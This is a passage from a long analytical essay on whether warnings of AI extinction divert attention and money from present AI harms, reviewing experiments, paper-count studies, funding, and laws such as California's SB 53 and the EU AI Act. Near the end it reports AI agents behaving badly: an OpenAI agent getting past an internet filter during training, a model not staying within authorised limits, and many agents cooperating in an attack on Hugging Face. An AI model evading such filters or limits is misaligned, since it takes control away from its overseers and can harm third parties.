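Only the first of these effects remains statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran, and it is evidence against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the claim but narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment didn't replicate that fall. Its reported p-value can be used to calculate a plausible range for the true effect, from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, so a difference between countries might explain the different results.

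The experiments have two larger limits. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without choosing between them, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave another story off it.

The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a result about individuals doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

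In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, although they came fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

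Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could distort its score. One message about a chatbot therapist, for example, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. The test also measured which messages people prefer, not whether hearing one weakens another. Even so, a theme that most people find so uncompelling is unlikely to distract them from jobs and children.

Trippenbach and his colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they want governments to act against catastrophic risks. They recommend talking to the public about jobs and children because they think warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise anyone. If campaigners follow this advice, concern about extinction will lead them to draw more attention to present harms.

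### Has safety research displaced ethics research?

Three studies use large collections of papers to examine how AI safety and AI ethics relate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measures how much each field discusses the other. Silva and Serena Oduro's study, which found few papers on race, also counts the papers each field publishes.

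| Study | Papers | Where they came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 83.1% of collaborations are within one field |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 | Two ethics conferences, plus safety papers from an existing collection, laboratories and individual researchers | 95.4% of papers don't engage with the other field in any depth |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers |

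#### Who works with whom

If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would be within one group. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1 per cent, so the fields are separate. However, the figure depends on how they sorted the authors. They searched each paper for words typical of safety or ethics and labelled authors by their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent), which combine to exactly 83.1 per cent if every author belongs to one side or the other. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side, and either choice makes the divide look sharper than it is.

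They also warn that a few people connect the two fields, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the structure of the network, in which a few people write a great many papers, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

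#### Whether they discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two. They call a paper "disengaged" if it scores low on both, and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but low scores can't show that anyone refused. A paper on a faster way to detect bias in loan software would score low simply because superintelligence isn't relevant to its topic. About a quarter of the ethics papers and 40 per cent of the safety papers mention the other field, mostly in passing.

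The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. Reading the reasons may have helped them correct real mistakes, but it also means the second check wasn't independent.

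Open hostility is rare in print. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more "critical bridging", in which the fields work on shared problems while being open about their disagreements.

Neither study shows whether one field grows at the other's expense. Cardiologists and dermatologists seldom write papers together or discuss each other's work, but that isn't evidence that cardiology takes money from dermatology.

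#### How much each field publishes

Silva and Oduro's study is more relevant here because it follows both fields over time. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. But ethics grew too, from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share of all accepted papers rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. The share of papers about neither subject fell from about 95 to 88 per cent.

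Safety research may be displacing ethics research even though the share for ethics is growing, because ethics might have grown faster without the boom in safety. Suppose a student who cares about fairness sees that most of the new jobs are in safety and writes her thesis on safety instead. A count of papers won't show that ethics has lost a researcher. To find such losses, someone would have to follow individual researchers as they change subjects, or compare universities that received money for safety with similar ones that didn't.

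The counts also depend on what "safety" means. Silva and Oduro define it narrowly, to cover misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and put general work on reliability in a separate category. They compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who studied largely the same conferences, for 4,317 papers in both collections. The labels matched for 81 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27 per cent of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning.

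Even on the narrow definition, little of this work is directly about extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Silva and Oduro use this to criticise safety researchers for neglecting the catastrophes they warn about. It also suggests that the growth of safety research is a poor measure of concern about extinction, since a company might pay for red-teaming just to stop its chatbot from giving embarrassing answers.

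Language models did the sorting here too. A second model agreed on which papers to keep for closer reading in 98 per cent of cases, but agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of those papers (a kappa of 0.46). One of the researchers then checked 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 73 per cent of them. This check could not catch papers that both models got wrong in the same way. Such mistakes could shift the yearly totals, but they are very unlikely to explain a 38-fold increase.

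### Who pays, and what else might they have paid for?

No complete accounts exist of the money either field receives, but some groups that work on present harms raised more after extinction became news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That month Ford also gave Gebru's institute a larger annual grant than it had in 2021. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a coalition called Humanity AI, which includes the Ford and MacArthur foundations, promised $500 million over five years to put people's interests first in the development of AI.

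Groups concerned with extinction also have rich supporters. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute about $665 million in 2021. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in one round of grants. These gifts and pledges cover different periods and purposes, so comparing them doesn't show which field is richer.

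Whether concern about extinction diverts money from other causes depends on what each donor would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy also funds global health and farm animal welfare. If its donors had never worried about extinction, their money would more likely have gone to malaria nets than to audits of hiring software. Concern about extinction may therefore have taken a great deal of money from other good causes but very little from AI ethics.

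Competition is more plausible when one manager divides a single budget, as in a company. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence alignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Both companies cut people who might have slowed their products down, whether those people worked on present harms or on extinction risk.

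Governments have also cut funding for research on present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on diversity and misinformation, which the Trump administration opposed. The cancellations probably did more damage to work on AI and discrimination than any grant for alignment has done.

Both fields are small compared with the industry they study. Swoboda and colleagues cite investment of $25.2 billion in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 amount. The $200 million that the ten foundations promised in November 2023 is less than 1 per cent of that investment.

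### Did politicians neglect present harms?

Catastrophic risk dominated the agenda most clearly at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered discrimination, threats to elections and other social harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. This argument is only partly convincing, because sexual deepfakes and the trade in data work cross borders too.

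*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them delay action on more immediate problems. The article also argues that neither side of the debate describes the harms facing poorer countries well, citing online disinformation in Kenya before today's chatbots existed.

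#### Laws in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised systems could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law on catastrophic risk, and within weeks he signed another law that requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. These cases show that one legislature can deal with present harms and catastrophic risk in the same few months, though California might still have done more for victims of present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

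#### What makes a company stop

Silva and Oduro give a better example of catastrophic risk shaping the rules. Most leading AI developers publish a document, often called a frontier safety framework, that lists the dangers that would make them add safeguards or halt work on a model. They usually set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, for hacking and for loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks cover it. So most companies would take new precautions if a model became much better at designing viruses, but not if it became much worse at assessing Black patients. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks about catastrophic risk, so the law now has the same omission.

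The omission matters less where other laws apply. No earlier law dealt with loss of control, but American employers already had to obey laws against discrimination, and a 2024 federal rule covers bias in hospitals' tools. However, these laws mostly bind the employer or hospital that uses a model, so they give the company that built it much less reason to test for discrimination before releasing it.

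#### The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The timing suggests that the change had more to do with politics than with fear of extinction. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had said that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI. An official body set up after warnings of catastrophe was giving up work on discrimination, which looks like what critics had predicted. But fraud and images of child abuse are also present harms, and people who fear extinction had not been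 using the word "security".

The American government made a similar choice in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidelines on AI risk, while also asking for tests of whether powerful models endanger national security. Officials who disliked work on bias had their own political reasons for stopping it, so fear of extinction is a poor explanation for these decisions. But critics can fairly say that this fear gave those officials an AI policy they could keep, which made it less obvious that they had cut work on present harms.

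### Do warnings of extinction serve AI companies?

Many critics go further and claim that the distraction is convenient for the industry, or even deliberate. Some say the warnings are advertising aimed at investors. In 2023 Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that much corporate AI research is hype and that outsiders can't reproduce it. Their examples include a Microsoft paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which claimed to find intelligence in the output of GPT-4.

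Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT's success better explains the investment in AI. It attracted investors, and the race that followed alarmed people. They add that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is imperfect, because the danger of cigarettes isn't what attracts buyers, while a machine that could outwit humanity might also be very good at making money. Meta is stronger evidence against the theory that warnings of extinction are advertising, because it has spent enormous sums on AI although its leaders didn't sign the 2023 statement on extinction.

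The other common accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A licence would take up a larger share of a new company's budget than of OpenAI's, so it could keep competitors out. If companies warned of catastrophe to obtain such rules, they should have welcomed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Instead, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after lawmakers had weakened it.

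Critics could reply that companies prefer vague warnings about the future to specific duties now. OpenAI's record partly supports them. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, even though Altman was publicly calling for regulation. But a company that talked about future risk to avoid regulation would presumably let its employees talk about it too. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers alleging that the company's contracts discouraged staff from warning regulators about safety. The simplest explanation is that companies resist all binding rules and say whatever helps them at the time.

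Companies can also use the distraction claim to resist regulation. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out nearer problems. Executives can quote Gebru to oppose a law on catastrophic risk, or Bostrom to oppose one on discrimination.

### The "TESCREAL" argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a deeper explanation than profit. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that both the drive to build AGI and the fear of it come from seven related ideologies, whose initials form the name:

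- *transhumanism*, the project of improving human bodies and minds through technology;
- *Extropianism*, an optimistic early form of transhumanism;
- *singularitarianism*, the expectation of an intelligence explosion;
- *cosmism*, the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe;
- *Rationalism*, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking;
- *effective altruism*, the attempt to do the most good by using evidence and calculation;
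- *longtermism*.

Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Silva and Oduro accept this history and emphasise the belief that intelligence is a single quantity by which people can be ranked, and the promise of a utopia that makes any smaller harm look minor. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton similarly told Rolling Stone that being replaced by a more intelligent machine was a more serious threat than discrimination.

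These remarks show that two influential people rank extinction above present harms. Whether they are right is a moral question, and the history of an idea can't settle it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped to invent the statistical methods that researchers now use to expose racial bias in medical software, and his aims don't affect whether those methods work. Likewise, whether Carlsmith's argument succeeds depends on its premises, none of which is about IQ, utopia or future generations.

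The seven ideologies also lead people to opposite conclusions. Some transhumanists want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, while the Rationalist Yudkowsky wants it banned. The label fits even worse now that people such as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon have joined the campaign against superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that treating everyone in AI safety as a committed longtermist is an oversimplification.

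The argument works better as an account of who has had influence. Silva and Oduro cite research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as a close community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping sources of money. A group like that can decide which dangers get a threshold in a company's framework, even if nobody in it wants to distract from present harms. People who know nobody affected by a false arrest or a wrongly refused benefit may not think of including such harms. Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should build systems for defined tasks, which they can test properly. They also conclude that engineers should stop trying to build AGI, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with them on that.

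## Where do the two programmes support each other, and where do they conflict?

Gebru and Torres object to AGI because the attempt to build it is already hurting people, while Yudkowsky and Soares object because it might kill people. Some researchers think both concerns are part of one process, in which the harms of today's systems gradually grow into an existential catastrophe.

### How ordinary harms might add up

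Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to such a catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the *decisive* route, a superintelligent system kills people or takes control in one overwhelming event. On the *accumulative* route, smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. AI ethicists already study most of these harms, such as manipulation and surveillance. None of them would end civilisation alone, but together they could leave a society too weak to survive a shock it would once have recovered from, such as a huge cyberattack.

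Suppose a severe crisis comes once a decade, and a healthy society has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each time. Its risk of collapse over a century is about 1 per cent. If years of false information and distrust raise the chance to 1 per cent per crisis, the risk over a century rises to almost 10 per cent. False information and distrust would then account for most of the danger, even if they never killed anyone directly.

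Nobody knows the real figures. The theory would be more useful if it showed which harms weaken societies in this way. Mass manipulation is a plausible candidate and a biased hiring program is a less obvious one, though the program's victims deserve a remedy even if it doesn't affect civilisation's chances of survival.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow route that needs no collapse in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument has roughly six steps:

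1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Competition pushes institutions to use the substitute, even if their leaders would rather not.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
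5. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to resist. For example, a company that has replaced its workers can spend the savings on lobbying against the taxes that would support them.
6. Eventually people can no longer regain their influence, and the loss is permanent.

This outcome doesn't require any AI system to seek power or deceive anyone. Each could do exactly what its owner asks, so aligning systems with their owners wouldn't prevent it. Vallor fears that people will hand over decisions because they trust machines too much, whereas in this account they do so because they would otherwise lose to competitors.

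The argument's early steps have some historical support. Governments that depend on oil revenue need taxpayers less, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. The weakest step is the one from losing economic importance to permanently losing political influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote.

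A defender can answer that a pensioner's vote counts because soldiers, police officers and civil servants would refuse to help a government that ignored an election. If AI did their jobs too, the government could ignore the election even if they refused. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on which jobs are automated. Replacing accountants would be much less dangerous than replacing police and soldiers, so legislators who accept the argument would know what to restrict first.

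*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both theories for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's theory, because a collapsing society would probably stop making advanced chips, which require reliable electricity, foreign suppliers and skilled staff. It is less of a problem for Kulveit's, in which the economy could thrive while people lost control of it.

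### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

People can also cooperate without accepting either theory. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that work on present systems can help people prepare for more powerful ones. For example, a method for explaining why software refused someone a loan might help engineers check the reasoning of a later system. However, some methods won't carry over, because they assume that the software isn't trying to mislead the person studying it. That assumption is reasonable for loan software, but a researcher who fears scheming can't rely on it.

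Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more political proposal in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people settle on a practical measure while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described a similar agreement among the thinkers UNESCO consulted about human rights in the 1940s. They could agree on a list of rights but not on the justification for it.

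Such agreements become harder to maintain when someone has to apply them. Suppose both communities support independent audits, and the auditor has money for 100 tests. One group wants to test for discrimination, and the other wants to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. They now have to discuss their different reasons for supporting audits, which they had set aside to reach the agreement.

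Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "critical bridging" to look for problems that both communities already need to solve. This doesn't require the communities to merge or share a philosophy. They identified five opportunities for joint work by examining the 163 papers in their collection that engage with the other field or try to combine the two.

The most common shared concern, raised in about three-quarters of the papers from each field, is whether tests measure what they are meant to. Both fields are also concerned that safeguards can interfere with one another. For example, methods that make language models less toxic can also bias them against marginalised groups. The remaining opportunities for joint work are the control of freely available models, the behaviour of many AI systems together, and public oversight of companies that are racing each other.

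The behaviour of many systems together gets the least attention, with only six papers, although hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. This behaviour also matters for discrimination. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers that use different hiring programs, and each program has an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her before the interview. Her chance of getting no interviews is about six in a million. If all ten employers use the same program and it gives the same answer every time, that chance is 30 per cent.

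For this part of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to group the papers by theme, without an independent check. They also set aside cases in which the two fields' goals are incompatible. The cooperation they found is mostly about values and governance. None of the 59 papers they class as critical bridging deals with making models resistant to attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that don't engage with the other field.

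### What each side would get from new rules

Bristow and colleagues observe that the two communities support many of the same policies. The table shows what each could gain from five of them.

| Policy | For people concerned with present harms | For people concerned with extinction | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | Evidence of discrimination | Evidence of dangerous abilities before release | What auditors test |
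| Incident reporting | A public record of who was hurt | Early warning from failures that killed nobody | Which incidents count |
| Liability | Compensation for victims | A reason for companies to take fewer risks | Disasters too large for any company to pay for |
| The EU's AI Act | Duties for uses such as hiring and policing | Duties for the most capable models | Which duties apply first |
| A slowdown or ban | Time for laws to catch up | Time for alignment research | Systems already in use |

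#### Audits and incident reports

Illinois legislators considered compulsory audits in SB 315. New York City's audit law for hiring tools shows how such rules can fail. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it. A developer that could decide whether its own model was dangerous enough to audit could avoid an audit in the same way. Both communities therefore have an interest in letting regulators decide who must be audited.

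The two programmes could more easily share a system for reporting incidents, but California's law, SB 53, leaves out most present harms. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives them in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to be reported only under a provision like the second, if at all. A model that consistently underestimated how ill Black patients were would probably not have to be reported.

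The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition. A "serious incident" can be a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One office could therefore learn about both a blackout and a discriminatory hiring tool. Surprisingly, public oversight, including audits and incident reports, comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as bridging but in only one of the 21 ethics papers.

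#### Liability

In *Only in San Francisco* (2026), Marketplace's report on a picnic held to discuss slowing AI, Matthew Khoriaty suggests treating AI companies like "people who are managing dangerous animals". Many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible for harm it causes, even if the keeper was careful. Under a similar rule for AI companies, the parents of a child who died after talking to a chatbot would not have to prove that its maker was negligent, but they would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death.

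A revised EU directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination, so a job applicant rejected because of discrimination still has to rely on other laws.

Liability law can't hold a company responsible for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should add punitive damages when an accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage, and the court finds that its developer had accepted a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million, so the developer might have to pay $110 million in all. The proposal would make companies care about near misses, but courts would need probability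 estimates that forecasters can't reliably supply.

#### The EU's two sets of duties

The AI Act regulates both how people use AI and how companies build it. Employers, police forces and banks have duties when they use AI for high-risk purposes, and so do the suppliers of these systems. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

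The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So the rules on the most capable models came first, and people rejected by hiring software have to wait for protection. The code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar emphasis. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An early draft also included large-scale discrimination in this list, but the final version does not.

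Critics of extinction warnings can fairly cite the postponement as a case in which present harms were given lower priority. Fear of extinction doesn't explain the delay, though, because its supporters mostly complained about costs to business and missing technical standards. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

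Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Both companies had already paused some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended external tests of its models' hacking skills and some riskier training. On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other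 training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses show that companies will stop valuable work when they can't contain their own systems. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop over a danger that hadn't yet caused an embarrassing incident. Each company also decided for itself when to restart. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, reporting that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI.

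The pauses did almost nothing directly for people whom AI already harms. Hiring programs, companion chatbots and apps that undress people in photographs stayed available. A longer slowdown would help those people only if governments used the time to regulate existing systems. A ban on superintelligence would have the same limit, since it would not stop a police force from buying more face recognition software.

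Some people want a slowdown without thinking much about extinction. At a picnic described by Marketplace, Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, supported international cooperation to slow the race because of recent hacking and attempts to use AI for espionage and weapons. She thinks better cybersecurity would make AI much safer. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, wants a complete stop because he expects a superhuman system to escape once and end everything. Both could sign the same petition today, but if companies secured their systems, Gunasekaran might be satisfied and Callender would still have reason to protest.

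### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

A developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone download, run and change the model. People who fear misuse or loss of control object that users can remove the safeguards from these "open-weight" models. A company can switch off a faulty model on its own computers, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

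In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that wide access to AI reduces it. He wants competing companies, open-weight models, and AI systems that check one another. He also says that open access helps defenders secure their websites. It probably does for organisations with good engineers, but a small hospital with old software and no security staff may gain less than an attacker.

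Naam said that to change his mind, he would have to believe that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree partly about facts. If no model could pose that risk, tight control would concentrate power dangerously for little benefit, but publishing the weights of a model that could would be an irreversible mistake.

People concerned with present harms are divided too. Open-weight models let independent researchers look for bias, and let people in poorer countries adapt a model without depending on an American company. But offenders can remove the developer's filters from freely available image generators, and have used such generators to make sexual images of children. Developers can reduce the conflict by giving outside researchers access first and publishing the weights later if the tests go well. This protects against dangers the researchers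 can find, but someone still has to decide who gets access.

### Safety in the model or in society

In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the industry's warnings of extinction are sincere, but think they are wrong and make AI safety harder to achieve. They also think governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes, and credit the effective altruism movement with saying so about pandemics.

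They regard biological weapons as an existing danger that AI makes worse, so here too they put resilience ahead of alignment. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that the new risks look much like old ones and need less sweeping remedies than either side thinks.

The two kinds of defence can work together. Suppose a model refuses nine in ten requests for help making a virus, and companies that sell DNA catch nine in ten of the dangerous orders that follow. If the failures are independent, one attempt in a hundred gets through. An attacker who removes the refusals from an open-weight model faces only the second check, and succeeds one time in ten. Society therefore has to rely more on its own defences as people can obtain powerful models more freely.

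Narayanan and Kapoor's account of pandemics also shows a difficulty with relying on those defences. In 2019 an expert report warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing for one would cost most countries $1 or $2 per person a year. Governments didn't pay, and even since Covid they have funded only part of what is needed. If governments neglect cheap protection against a familiar danger, making developers secure and test their models may be quicker than waiting for society to become resilient. The developer is also the first line of defence against a system that itself tries to escape control.

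Whether to seek safety in the model or in society therefore depends partly on the danger. Better checks on DNA orders would help against a person who misuses a chatbot, and better network security would help against agents that break into another company's computers. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, no defence people could build would hold for long.

#### How broad should the movement be?

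AI as Normal Technology also criticises the media for paying more attention to extinction than to better-supported dangers. The Hugging Face attack got far less coverage than Coxon's resignation. But warnings from insiders don't always attract as much attention as Coxon's did. Fortune (2026) reports that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 over its neglect of safety drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million in two days. Coxon's post reached many times more people. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was partly because AI safety researchers were eager to speak to journalists, and partly because people learned that executives feared a catastrophe and kept racing anyway.

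Attention also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In a March 2026 experiment by the Social Change Lab, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction made them least willing to act. Messages about extinction also did worst in the American test. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recommends that AI safety advocates give up some control of their message to win wider support.

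In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) defends the people who issue these warnings. He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. This is a good answer to people who call the warnings a marketing trick, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree that the warnings are sincere.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues for a broader idea of AI safety, modelled on aviation and medicine. Legislators could then act on failures they can observe without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible, and security engineers and ethicists would have reason to join the same coalition. This approach wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect no second attempt after a failure with superintelligence. Rules for observable failures would reduce many risks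 but would not by themselves justify the ban they want.

Calling both programmes "AI safety" also causes problems. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Yudkowsky says that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also asks people to be precise about what worries them. Others feared that conservatives would come to see all AI safety as "woke". That fear looks reasonable now that governments have removed work on bias from their AI safety programmes.

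These objections are to a shared name, but people can form a coalition without one, as Aguirre's own institute did with unions and faith groups in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The declaration lists its principles separately, so a government could adopt those on corporate accountability without accepting any claim about extinction.
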